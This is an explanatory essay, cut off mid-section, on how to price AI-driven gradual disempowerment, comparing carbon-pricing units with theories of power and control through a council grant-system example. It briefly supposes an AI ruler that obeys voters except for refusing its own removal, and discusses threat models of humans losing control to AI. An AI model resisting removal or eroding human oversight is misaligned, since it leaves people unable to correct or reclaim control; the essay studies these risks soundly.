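# Choosing a unit of account for human control over societal decisions

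## Why does a price need a unit, and what makes a ton of carbon dioxide work as one?

A unit of account is the quantity in which people count a harm or a good, so that they can add amounts, compare them and put a price on them. Money is the unit of account for a firm's costs, and the metric ton of carbon dioxide is the unit for most climate policy. Some AI researchers worry about a harm that has no such unit, which they call gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in many small steps, without any takeover. Each replacement may be sensible on its own. If together they do damage, a standard remedy from economics would be to charge for each act that adds to it, and that charge would need a unit. Candidates include the number of decisions that people delegate to AI, the money at stake in them, the share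 of all decisions that AI systems make, indices of voting power, and measures of what people can still bring about.

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to hand decisions on home-repair grants to an AI system. Officials currently read 5,000 applications a year and pay out £4 million. The system would approve or reject each application, and an official could reverse the result. The council would save money and applicants would hear back sooner. But the councillors also suspect that arrangements like this, repeated in thousands of public bodies, weaken people's collective control over their society, and they want to count their own contribution as a cost. To do that, they need an amount, which could be one delegation, 5,000 decisions, £4 million, or the share of the council's business that people would no longer settle themselves. These amounts can change independently. If the council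 doubled every grant, the money would double but the number of decisions would stay the same.

### How a price on each act works

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The traditional remedy for such a cost is a tax equal to it, so that whoever decides has to take it into account. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie traces this remedy to the economist Arthur Pigou, writing in 1920, in *Constructing Emissions Markets*, a chapter of his book *Material Markets* (2009). A per-act price is a charge of this kind, or a cost that someone enters in a decision, for each unit of harm that one act adds to a total. The price per unit, p, comes from an estimate of how much harm a unit does, and the quantity, q, comes from the act itself. The charge is p times q, so it can't be calculated without a q.

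With a price, unlike with direct orders, no one needs to have all the information. The Toronto economist J. H. Dales, who wrote about pollution of the Great Lakes in 1968, pointed out that an authority could not work out the cheapest way to share a cut among polluters, because it would need to solve thousands of equations with information it could not get. With a flat fee per ton of waste, each polluter compares the fee with the cost of cutting back and decides alone. This scheme depends on an assumption that Dales makes only briefly, that an authority can translate different waste products into "equivalent tons".

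The price per unit of a greenhouse gas is called its social cost, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines as the monetary value of the net harm to society from emitting one metric ton of the gas in a given year. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimates it with four models run in sequence. The first projects population, income and emissions, the second converts emissions into temperatures, the third converts temperatures into monetary losses, and the fourth discounts future losses back to the year of the emission. Analysts add a small pulse of the gas to the projection and calculate how much the discounted losses grow. With a discount rate that starts near 2 percent, the social cost of carbon dioxide is $190 a ton for emissions in 2020 and $230 a ton for emissions in 2030, both in 2020 dollars. A company that plans to emit 1,000 tons in 2030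 could then list $230,000 alongside its other costs.

Leaving an item out of the accounts amounts to valuing it at zero. In 2008 a US appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the government had not counted the benefit of lower emissions, whose value, the judges wrote, "is certainly not zero". EPA acknowledges that its own estimates do this too, for example by leaving out most of the damage from extreme weather. The councillors with the grant system are now doing the same with lost control, since their accounts have no line for it.

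The official standing of these prices has changed several times. A 2017 presidential order disbanded the working group that had set the US government's earlier values, and EPA then used figures that tried to count only harm within the United States. A 2021 order brought the group back. In January 2025, another order disbanded it again and told EPA to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions. The 2023 figures should therefore not be read as current US policy, though they remain useful as estimates with a published method. The dispute in those years was over the dollars per ton and did not require redefining the ton.

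### Four properties of the ton

A ton of carbon dioxide works as a unit partly because people can measure it without capturing any gas. When fuel burns, 12 tons of carbon combine with 32 tons of oxygen to make 44 tons of carbon dioxide, so each ton of carbon makes 44/12, or about 3.67, tons of the gas. An operator can therefore calculate emissions from the amount of fuel used and its carbon content. A thousand tons of coal that is 70 percent carbon makes about 2,570 tons of carbon dioxide if all of it burns.

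The European Union's Emissions Trading Scheme, which began in 2005 and requires large installations to hold a permit for each ton they emit, relies on this arithmetic. Operators calculate their emissions by multiplying the amount of fuel by an emission factor (carbon dioxide per unit of fuel) and an oxidation factor (the proportion that burns). MacKenzie's essay *The Political Economy of Carbon Trading*, in the London Review of Books, describes what this meant at his university, Edinburgh. Two of its heat and power plants were large enough to fall under the scheme, and the boiler-house meters already used for the gas bill began to measure emissions as well.

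The boiler's location also makes no difference. Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough for winds to mix it around the globe, so a ton from Edinburgh and a ton from Shanghai warm the planet by the same amount. A regulator can therefore set one price per ton, wherever it is emitted. For many other pollutants, the harm depends on where they are released. Sulphur dioxide from a power station, for example, falls as acid rain on particular forests and lakes, so the harm from a ton depends on what lies downwind.

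Tons of carbon dioxide can be added because they measure mass. Economists and scientists call this property additivity, meaning that the amounts from separate acts sum to the total. Two boilers that emit 300 and 500 tons in a year emit 800 tons together, no matter who owns them or how the year is divided into months.

The last property is that global warming rises nearly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. This is because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra ton traps a little less heat as the concentration climbs, but the oceans also become less able to absorb carbon and heat. The running total therefore predicts warming fairly well, and it matters little whether a ton is emitted in 1990 or 2030.

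These properties let a price per ton represent the harm of one act. Let E be cumulative emissions, k the warming that each ton causes, and D the harm to society at a given level of warming. An act that emits q tons raises the harm from D(kE) to D(k(E + q)). Since q is tiny beside E, the increase is very nearly k × D′(kE) × q, where D′ is the rate at which harm grows with warming. The factor k × D′(kE) is the same for every emitter, and it is the price per ton. (In practice economists also discount over time, which changes this factor but leaves the harm proportional to q.) The price can rise as the world warms and grows richer, and EPA's central figure does, reaching $410 a ton for emissions in 2080. Tons add exactly, but dollars of harm add only for small changes in emissions, so multiplying today's price by all the tons ever emitted would not give the total damage.

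### Where convention comes in

A ton of carbon dioxide stops being a purely physical unit when it is also used to count other greenhouse gases. Methane, the main component of natural gas, traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, ton for ton, but most of it breaks down in the air within a couple of decades. To count both gases in one unit, somebody has to choose an exchange rate.

The usual one is the global warming potential, or GWP. Imagine releasing one ton of a gas x today. Let a stand for the extra heat that each remaining unit of a gas traps, and c(t) for the amount still in the air after t years. Over a horizon of H years,

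GWP(x) = ∫₀ᴴ aₓ cₓ(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ a_CO₂ c_CO₂(t) dt

Global warming potential (GWP) is the heat that a ton of a gas traps over a given period, divided by the heat that a ton of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Methane's GWP is higher over a short period than a long one, because much of carbon dioxide's effect comes later.

Physics does not determine the time horizon H. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, offered 20, 100 and 500 years in its first report in 1990, with no special reason for any of them, and governments adopted 100 under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The IPCC's sixth and latest assessment puts the 100-year value for methane at 29.8 for fossil sources and 27.0 for non-fossil sources. The 20-year value for fossil methane is 82.5. The IPCC's *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies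 and metrics* (2021) also cover alternative measures called global temperature potentials, which compare how much warmer the planet is at the end of the period, regardless of the warming before then.

The social costs of methane and carbon dioxide give another exchange rate between the two gases. EPA's central estimates for emissions in 2030 are $2,400 for a ton of methane and $230 for a ton of carbon dioxide, a ratio of about 10.4. For 2020 the estimates are $1,600 and $190, a ratio of 8.4. Suppose a gas company's pipeline leaks 10 tons of methane in 2030, and the company pays $230 for each ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

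| Exchange rate | Tons of CO₂ per ton of methane | The leak in tons of CO₂ | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP over 20 years | 82.5 | 825 | $189,750 |
| GWP over 100 years | 29.8 | 298 | $68,540 |
| Ratio of EPA's social costs, 2030 | 10.4 | 104 | $24,000 |

The same leak costs the company almost eight times as much under the first rate as under the last, though the quantity of methane and the price of carbon dioxide are the same. The gap arises because a 100-year GWP gives equal weight to every year of the century after the emission and none to later years, while EPA's projections run to 2300. In those projections, carbon dioxide goes on doing harm long after the methane has gone, so the ratio depends on how heavily the analyst discounts the future. For 2030, it is 13.6 at the highest of EPA's three discount rates and 8.4 at the lowest.

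If the only purpose is to set a per-act price, the ratio of social costs is the better choice, because the charge is meant to equal the harm and GWP measures trapped heat. But the ratio depends on disputed discount rates and damage estimates, while GWP requires only atmospheric physics and an agreed time horizon. EPA also leaves out ground-level ozone, which methane helps form, and ocean acidification from carbon dioxide, two effects that would move the ratio in opposite directions. Anyone who wants a figure stable enough to write into law may reasonably prefer GWP, because its time horizon is fixed by treaty.

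People had to do this conversion before markets could trade in "carbon". MacKenzie's *Making things the same* (2009) examines how different gases became commensurable, or countable on one scale, and how accountants struggled to find a standard treatment for the right to emit. The ton itself was not in doubt, but the permit was hard to classify. One accountant told MacKenzie, for *Constructing Emissions Markets*, that it had some features of a government grant, an intangible asset, inventory and a financial instrument. A proposed accounting rule met so much criticism that its drafters withdrew it in 2005. Companies were already trading permits by then, so a unit can evidently function while experts still disagree about what sort of thing it is.

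### Five practical tests

Experience with carbon suggests five tests for any other unit. The unit has to attach to a single act, and people have to be able to measure it. Amounts of it have to add up, and a given amount has to stand for the same thing in different settings. Finally, those who pay have to find it hard to game. Carbon dioxide from a large boiler does well on all five, and cases where carbon accounting has gone wrong show what passing each test requires.

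Attaching an amount to one act is simple when a single operator burns metered fuel, but difficult when the amount depends on what would have happened otherwise. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, investors from industrialised countries earned credits for emissions that their projects in developing countries prevented, which cannot be metered. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) notes that a project should ideally receive one credit for each ton it avoids, but that any one project probably receives more or fewer. The council with the grant system could face the same difficulty if neighbouring councils, or its own contractors, would have brought in the AI system anyway.

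Measurement errors must be small enough that a charge can be defended in a dispute. Estimates of carbon dioxide from burning fuel are accurate to within perhaps 2 percent. MacKenzie reports that the typical uncertainty for all of a country's greenhouse gases together ranges from 4 to 21 percent. The officials who designed the European scheme left out every gas except carbon dioxide because they thought they could not monitor the others robustly, and critics were already predicting "smoke and mirrors". As a result, methane had no price under the scheme in its first years.

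A total is wrong if two of its entries count the same thing, and the IPCC gives two values for methane, 29.8 and 27.0, partly to prevent this. A ton of methane eventually turns into about 2.75 tons of carbon dioxide, which is close to the difference between the two values. An accountant who has already recorded that carbon elsewhere should use the lower value, and one who has not should use the higher. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* exists because practitioners find the choice confusing, with the relevant passages scattered over three sections of the IPCC's reports. People who count decisions can surely count the same one twice too, for instance when one AI system's recommendation feeds into another's.

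Tons of carbon dioxide are harder to compare when some come from aircraft. Aircraft emit carbon dioxide as boilers do, but they also emit nitrogen oxides and create vapour trails and extra high cloud. The London Review of Books essay puts their total effect on the climate at two to five times that of the carbon dioxide alone. A ton from a jet engine therefore comes with more harm than a ton from a boiler, and a flat price per ton does not reflect the difference. *The commensurability of carbon* (Dalsgaard, 2013) discusses the broader objection that carbon could become a universal yardstick for matters, such as development and the environment, that some people think belong to separate moral spheres. A composite unit for different kinds of control would face the same objection, and control may also lack a physical quantity that could serve as its unit.

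How easily a number can be gamed depends partly on who else checks it. Fuel bills are fairly hard to falsify because the supplier wants to charge for all the fuel delivered and the buyer doesn't want to pay for more. European operators instead found leeway in the factors used to convert fuel into emissions. A plant that burned coal richer in carbon than the standard factor assumed could choose that factor and understate its emissions by around 2 percent. Across thousands of plants, that is enough to affect the balance of supply and demand for permits.

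A conversion rate can also create an incentive to produce the harm. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and carbon accounting treated a ton of it as about 12,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Burning it off is relatively cheap, and at an assumed price of only €5 per credit, a factory would earn €60,000 for each ton it destroyed. By 2007, almost a third of the credits in the Clean Development Mechanism's pipeline came from 15 large projects to prevent emissions of such gases, and critics feared that investors would build new refrigerant plants to earn credits for destroying the waste gas.

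## What would a unit of human control have to track?

A unit can pass most of the practical tests and still count the wrong thing. Suppose the council with the grant system counted the letters it posts each year. Each letter belongs to a single act, and letters are easy to measure and add up, but a fall in their number would not in itself show a loss of human control. To choose a better unit, the councillors need to know what people stand to lose when decisions pass to AI systems. Theorists have given several answers, and a delegation that looks harmless on one of them can look serious on another.

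### How people steer institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, and that people keep them that way through both explicit and implicit control. Explicit control includes voting, striking, boycotting a company and choosing an employer. Implicit control arises because institutions need people in order to function. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, even if they never ask it to. Similarly, shoppers can reliably buy coffee because they have money to spend, mostly because they can do work that others will pay for.

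The implicit means of control are easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without them. At the council, the officials who read grant applications notice when a rule produces silly results, complain to their managers, and occasionally bend the rule. Nobody set this up as a form of control, but it keeps the scheme close to what residents would accept. An AI system that applied the rule exactly as written would remove this control, even though residents would keep all their votes.

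As AI systems take over more of the work, institutions lose their reason to accommodate people. Explicit means of control also weaken, since a strike threatens an employer much less once AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on human judgment at every step will lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. A remedy in one area can also cause problems in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they like, but they now rely for that income on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

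Most of this is a forecast. The nearest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a government can become more independent of its people. The comparison is suggestive, but oil states differ from other states in many ways, and Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one.

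### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may even grow richer, but they have less say over the direction of society. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In government, relative disempowerment could look like success, with crime falling, services improving and elections going ahead, while politicians increasingly turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

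Measures of welfare would miss this, because welfare may be rising. Measures of people's share of resources can overstate the loss of control. Suppose an economy grows tenfold, AI-run businesses account for all the growth, and people command the same resources as before. Their share has dropped from 100 percent to 10 percent. If prices hold, they can still heat their homes as before, but they will find it harder to outbid an AI-run business for a building site or to match its lobbying. How much control they have lost depends on what they are trying to do.

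Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They suggest indicators for each domain, such as labour's share of income and the complexity of legislation, but these can't be used to tell the two apart until someone defines displacement. Their own terms show why this is hard. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a social system satisfies what people want, and they call people disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. By these definitions, a society could be perfectly aligned while its people were completely disempowered, if its institutions kept giving them what they wanted for reasons unrelated to their actions.

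### Making a difference and moving others

On the simplest account, a person influences an outcome if it would have been different had they acted differently. This account suits a per-act price, which is also based on the difference an act makes. But it includes things that people wouldn't call control. If an applicant leaves a box on a form blank and the AI system rejects the application as a result, the applicant has influenced the outcome without controlling it.

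The same account misses control that people exercise together. Suppose seven councillors vote six to one to buy the system. If any one of them had voted the other way, the motion would still have passed, so no single councillor made a difference. The account therefore gives each councillor zero control, and the total is zero even though the council decided the matter.

In his 1990 article *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes impact from influence. A person's impact is the difference they can make alone, by voting for or choosing one option over another. Their influence also includes the difference they can make by leading other people to believe, vote or choose as they do. If a government censors one citizen and lets another speak, each still has one vote, so their impact is equal, but the censored citizen has less influence.

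An official at the grants desk can also have impact without much influence. Suppose she must sign every approval and the AI system only recommends. She has all the impact, since no grant is approved without her signature. But if she has no time to read the files and nearly always follows the recommendation, most of the influence has moved to the system and to whoever configured it, and a record of who signed would not show this change.

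That shift may be reasonable. Dworkin rejects equal influence as an ideal, partly because he sees nothing wrong with people listening to someone who has studied a subject or earned their trust. An official who follows a system with a good record could offer the same defence. The amount of influence transferred therefore does not by itself show how much harm was done.

Dworkin also imagines a representative who always votes as most constituents wish, because elections are frequent and recalling a representative is easy. Learning that this representative personally favours a tax cut gives no more reason to expect a vote for it than learning the same about any other constituent. The case suggests measuring a person's influence by how much knowing their wishes changes the odds of an outcome. But knowing someone's wishes can change the odds even when that person does not steer the outcome. If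 residents take their opinions from the same AI system that decides on their grants, their opinions will predict its decisions very well, and the residents will look influential.

Dworkin observes that citizens of a dictatorship have equal political power because they have none. A unit that only compared people with one another would therefore miss a loss that fell on everybody. A unit that added up each person's influence might miss a loss of people's ability to act together. When currency traders drive up the yen, each acts alone, and the result is just the combined effect of their trades. An orchestra, however, can only perform if its members play as an orchestra. Dworkin thinks democracy should resemble the orchestra, with the people acting together and each person still judging for themselves. If he is right, citizens could keep their votes and their freedom to speak but lose the parties,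 meetings and newspapers through which they act as a public, and the sum of their individual influence might barely change.

### Power and luck

In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. The sociologists Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. With L for luck and D for decisiveness,

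L = P(you get what you want, if you do nothing)

D = P(you get what you want, if you try) − L

so a person who tries succeeds with probability L + D. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but this doesn't make it more powerful.

Suppose the councillors want grants to go to the poorest households first. When officials run the scheme, this happens in 60 percent of cases if the councillors leave it alone and in 90 percent if they issue an instruction, so L is 0.6 and D is 0.3. A new AI system then replaces the officials and puts the poorest first in 95 percent of cases, whether or not the councillors issue an instruction. L rises to 0.95 and D falls to zero, so the councillors get the result they want more often than before but can no longer influence it.

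Decisiveness in a single situation can mislead, though, because D can never exceed 1 − L. Another system might also put the poorest first 95 percent of the time but obey every instruction. Its D would be only 0.05, so the councillors would seem to have almost as little say over it as over the system that ignores them. But if they decided to start with the homes in the worst repair, which either system would do by itself in only 20 percent of cases, D would rise to 0.8 for the obedient system and stay at zero for the other.

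Barry therefore defines power over a range of situations. A person has more power the more opposition they can overcome, whether or not they ever meet any. Barry was thinking of opposition from other people, but the idea also applies to a machine that would otherwise do something else. This definition makes power hard to measure, since much of it lies in situations that have not arisen. Formal metrics of human power try to quantify this kind of range.

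Barry's distinction also helps to explain the implicit means of control. Citizens get schools and roads without demanding them, partly because the state needs healthy, educated workers, so they could be either powerful or lucky. The political scientist Keith Dowding, whose work Lukes and Haglund criticise, calls a group "systematically lucky" if the structure of society gets it what it wants without the group having to act. His example is capitalists, whose interests politicians protect without being asked. He adds that a powerful group can respond when someone challenges its interests, but a group that is only lucky cannot.

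Citizens whose labour and taxes the state needs can respond if it serves them badly, so the good schools and roads they seem to have by luck are partly due to power they aren't using. Once AI systems do the work, the schools and roads may stay just as good for years, out of habit or goodwill, but citizens will have lost that power and will be relying on luck. A unit that recorded only what people receive would miss this loss during those years.

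Lukes and Haglund object that "luck" is the wrong word for an advantage that people's choices keep in place. Capitalists constrain governments simply by going about their business, because an elected government's prospects depend on how the economy does. Capitalists' power also varies with institutions, as a comparison of Scandinavia with other countries shows. Lukes and Haglund conclude that every definition of power carries a moral and political viewpoint, including those presented as purely analytical. If they are right, no unit of control can be neutral. That need not rule out having a unit, since the 100-year horizon for methane is also a convention, but those who choose the unit will have to defend it on more than technical grounds.

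### Checks, and the ability to take back

Suppose an AI system runs a country and always does what most voters want. It has no hidden agenda, and it changes course when voters change their minds. It behaves like Dworkin's obedient representative, except that it faces no elections or recall and nobody can dismiss it.

On the accounts discussed so far, these voters have lost very little. Their votes still move outcomes, they can still persuade each other, and they get their way over a huge range of possible wishes, so they have power in Barry's sense and aren't merely lucky. The only wish the system won't carry out is that it be removed. A unit that counted each kind of outcome equally would record this as one loss among thousands. Yet the voters' control over all the other outcomes depends on being able to remove the system, because without that ability they would have no remedy if a software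 update made it less responsive to their wishes.

A long tradition in political thought, usually called republicanism, holds that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may get everything he asks for, but only as long as the master chooses. AI researchers sometimes use a narrower idea. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 paper in which Bales describes domination as AI systems actively exercising power over people. That description would not cover a system that could overrule people but never does.

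Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not "a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. People want the sun to rise and it always does, but they don't control it. This condition excludes much of what Barry calls luck. Chin and colleagues also require that people can drop or replace their goals as they learn and as circumstances change.

They don't think people need control over AI systems as such, as long as people can still get what they care about. So they might agree that voters under the obliging system are in control for now. But they also require enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and they compare this to a heating system, which needs enough power for a blizzard as well as a mild day. The right to dismiss a ruler is this kind of capacity. In their view, a society might no longer count as a democracy if its elections are too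 far apart or if it has no way to remove leaders who undermine it between elections.

A town can have a check on power or the ability to take power back, and it can have either without the other. Suppose residents can vote every four years to scrap the grant system, but nobody can appeal against a refusal. The town can take the power back, but until it does, applicants are subject to unchecked power. Now suppose a tribunal can overturn any refusal, but the council has dismissed its grant officials and can't run the scheme without the system. Every refusal can be checked, but the town can't take the power back.

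*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes dependence from permanent disempowerment by whether people can take control back. It defines permanent disempowerment as requiring both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means of restoring it. Temporary delegation does not meet that standard. In a one-month trial where the system decides every grant and nobody may intervene, people have no impact or influence on the decisions and no check on them. But the trial ends on a fixed date and officials then resume making the decisions, so by that standard it is no step towards permanent loss as long as nothing else has changed.

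This standard makes sense for a threat to the whole of humanity, but it is too lenient as a complete account of control. Taking back authority doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. A family that spent the month without heating because the system wrongly refused to pay for a boiler is not helped by officials making the next decision.

### Control is a level, and a price needs a change

All of these accounts describe the condition that people are in at some moment. Sienicki and Sienicki write H(t) for the level of human agency at time t, where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong influence. They offer it as shorthand and stress that nobody has calibrated the scale. A per-act price needs something else, which is the amount by which one act lowers the level:

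harm of an act = H without the act − H with the act

This kind of calculation works for carbon dioxide because each act is tiny beside the total and a ton does the same damage whoever emits it. Control may behave differently. Suppose the council could take back the grant scheme using either its own trained officials or officials on loan from the next town. If it dismisses its own officials, it can still take the scheme back with the next town's help. If the next town then dismisses its officials too, the council can no longer take the scheme back, and the whole loss appears to come from the next town's act. If the two had acted in the opposite order, the whole loss would have appeared to come from the council's act. If each dismissal is instead compared with a world in which both towns keep their staff, neither causes any loss, and the two zeros do not add up to the actual loss.

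The problem reverses when people need several things at once. If taking back the scheme requires both trained officials and readable records, people can no longer take it back once they lose either one, and losing the other afterwards makes no further difference. Kulveit and colleagues list where such tipping points lie among the open questions.

With millions of delegations, nobody knows which will remove the last back-up. If one in a thousand does, each could reasonably be charged its expected harm, a thousandth of the loss. This requires sorting delegations into groups with similar risks. A charge based on the average across all delegations would be far too low for a town that dismisses the last trained officials in the region and too high for one that automates its parking permits.

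Measuring only today's level of control also misses part of the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a description of a society at one moment cannot show whether its losses are permanent, so they use a separate quantity for the probability of avoiding permanent loss. An act can lower that probability without changing today's level of control. If the council shreds its old case manuals, no grant decision changes, but returning to human decisions later becomes harder.

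Duration is also hard to account for, because a delegation continues for as long as the council leaves it in place. An emission is over once the gas is released, even though its effects continue. The council could record the loss of control once, when it signs the contract, or for each year that the contract runs. These two methods would give very different ratios between a month's trial and a permanent handover.

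### Three tests of substance

The accounts differ on what control is, but together they suggest three tests that a unit should meet. These tests concern what the unit tracks, while those drawn from carbon concern how well it works in practice.

The unit should distinguish AI that helps people control decisions from AI that displaces their control. Suppose two councils each put 5,000 grant applications a year through AI software. In the first, the software translates forms and tells applicants which papers are missing, so officials hear from people who used to give up. When the councillors change their priorities, the grants awarded change too. In the second, the software approves and rejects applications, and new priorities have no effect on what it does. A count of applications processed would be the same for both councils.

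Barry's distinction gives a reasonable way to tell help from displacement. Help increases what people can achieve by trying, including things the system would not have done anyway, while displacement may leave them with only better luck. Whether a system helps or displaces people can differ between levels of decision. Chin and colleagues separate operational goals from broader tactical and strategic ones, and they observe that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. For example, councillors who hand over the sorting of forms may have more time and better information for setting priorities. The harm assigned to that delegation might then have to be negative.

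The unit should also track influence that comes before the final choice. Officials in two other councils sign every decision themselves. In one, they read the whole file and form a view before seeing the software's recommendation. In the other, the software drafts the criteria, decides which applications reach an official and writes the summaries officials read. The officials' impact is the same in both councils, but the software has far more influence in the second. Lukes and Haglund argue that powerful people can shape options and agendas before any open contest begins, so that opposition may never appear. They can also shape beliefs. Supporters of repealing the US estate tax often said repeal would help small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed. If AI systems similarly changed what people wanted, a unit that compared outcomes with wishes would show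 no loss of control, because the two would still match.

Finally, the unit should track whether people can reverse the delegation. Two councils might sign the same contract with the same supplier, with a right to cancel at a month's notice. One keeps a few trained officials and readable records, and processes a batch of applications by hand every year to stay in practice. The other has let its officials go and stores its records in a format that only the supplier's software can open. Only the first council could run the scheme itself once the contract ended.

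## Can delegated decisions be counted?

For a council that wants to put a figure on lost control, the closest equivalent to a ton of carbon dioxide is a delegated decision, a choice that a person or institution hands to an AI system, whether or not they can take it back. Decisions seem to come in whole numbers, and software can log each one. If the system decided 5,000 grant applications a year and the council charged itself £1 for each, it would enter £5,000 a year in its accounts against the savings on staff. But it is hard to define what counts as one decision.

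### One decision or ten thousand

Over two years the system would process 10,000 applications. At a penny for each delegated decision, the council would owe £100 if each application involves a separate decision. But the councillors could say that they delegated only once, when they voted to adopt the system and its rules, and that the system has simply applied those rules since, so they owe a penny. The software and the applicants are the same under both descriptions, and other descriptions are possible too.

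| What counts as one decision | Decisions in two years | Charge at 1p each |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the system | 1 | £0.01 |
| Each weekly batch of applications | 104 | £1.04 |
| Each application | 10,000 | £100 |
| Each of four checks on an application | 40,000 | £400 |

Philosophers of action have had the same difficulty counting actions that involve no money. In 1963, Donald Davidson described a person who flips a switch, which turns on a light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counted one action with four descriptions, while Alvin Goldman later argued for counting several distinct acts. Observing the person more closely would not settle which count is right.

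Decisions can be counted only after someone has settled where one ends and the next begins, and the total depends on where they draw the line. Measuring in tons avoids this problem because mass doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

A charge would give people a reason to change what counts as one decision. The council's supplier could redesign the software so that once a month it ranks all the waiting applications in a single pass and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The council would then truthfully report 12 decisions a year instead of 5,000, though applicants would have no more say than before.

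Councils would gain by splitting decisions if the government paid them for each one instead of charging them. If it paid £1 for every decision that officials took back from AI systems, much as the Clean Development Mechanism rewarded companies for emissions they prevented, a council could break each human decision into ten sign-offs and collect ten times as much. An exemption for small decisions would also encourage splitting, because a £10,000 grant could become ten decisions on £1,000 stages of the same repair. Inspectors would find splitting harder to challenge than a wrong emission factor, because a laboratory can test an emission factor but not a count of decisions.

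A regulator could set by convention what counts as one decision, as governments did when they chose a 100-year horizon for comparing methane with carbon dioxide. The most sensible rule is probably to count one decision for each person whose case the system settles. This gives 5,000 decisions a year for the grant scheme, and ranking applicants monthly would not reduce that number.

The rule fails for choices made earlier in the process. Suppose the council also has an AI system draft the eligibility criteria. If that counts as one decision, it adds only a five-thousandth to the year's total, even though it shapes every case. If it counts once per applicant, the total doubles, and much of the same influence is counted twice, first in the criteria and then in their application. The methane convention compares two gases that both trap heat, but writing a rule and applying it share no physical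 effect that a convention for decisions could use to compare them.

The rule also gives a decision about a parking permit the same weight as a decision to take a child into care. Weighting each decision by the money at stake might help with some comparisons, but it would change the unit from decisions to money.

### What laws and registers count

Courts have had to rule on what counts as a decision. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score could be such a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay and passes the score to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held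 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants might get no explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

Under this approach, a software recommendation could qualify as a decision if council officials sign every grant but rely heavily on the software, which a count of signatures would miss. But the ruling was about one person's rights and doesn't explain how to total decisions. If one score goes to ten lenders and all of them refuse a loan, an accountant could record one decision by the agency, ten by the lenders, or eleven in all. Whether a lender draws "strongly" on a score is also a matter of degree. A judge can settle that in a disputed case, but a charge on millions of loans would need a rule that companies could apply without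 going to court.

The largest official attempt to log individual decisions concerns online content. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, hides it or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements to the European Commission's public database. Platforms have filed billions of them since September 2023, marking each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. On its face, the database is a running count of delegated decisions that also records how far each one was delegated.

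The count in this database depends heavily on the unit. A platform that deletes a spammer's 1,000 posts one at a time files 1,000 statements, while one that closes the spammer's account can file a single statement, even though closing the account is more drastic. The database also records only restrictions. If a filter scans a million posts and removes 100, it has made a choice about each of the million, but the platform reports 100 decisions. If the filter became far more lenient, the number of reported decisions would fall even though it still screened every post.

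Platforms also fill in the automation field themselves. If two companies each have a moderator glance at posts that software has already marked for removal, one might report the decisions as "not automated" and the other as "partially automated". A combined total of automated decisions would then reflect reporting habits as much as actual automation. One marketplace that screened every product listing each day could also report more decisions than all the social networks combined, and the total would then mostly reflect the number of listings. The database is still useful for following one platform over time, as long as that platform's reporting practice stays the same.

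Governments elsewhere use a much coarser unit. Under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool, so the grant system would appear as one entry whether it handled five applications a year or 5,000. These records help residents learn that the system exists, but if councils were charged per record, they would be tempted to combine all their software into one tool.

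### Tokens, the meter that already runs

Counting tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, avoids some of these problems because companies already bill for them. Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay by the token, so their invoices also record usage, much as the gas bill did for Edinburgh's boilers.

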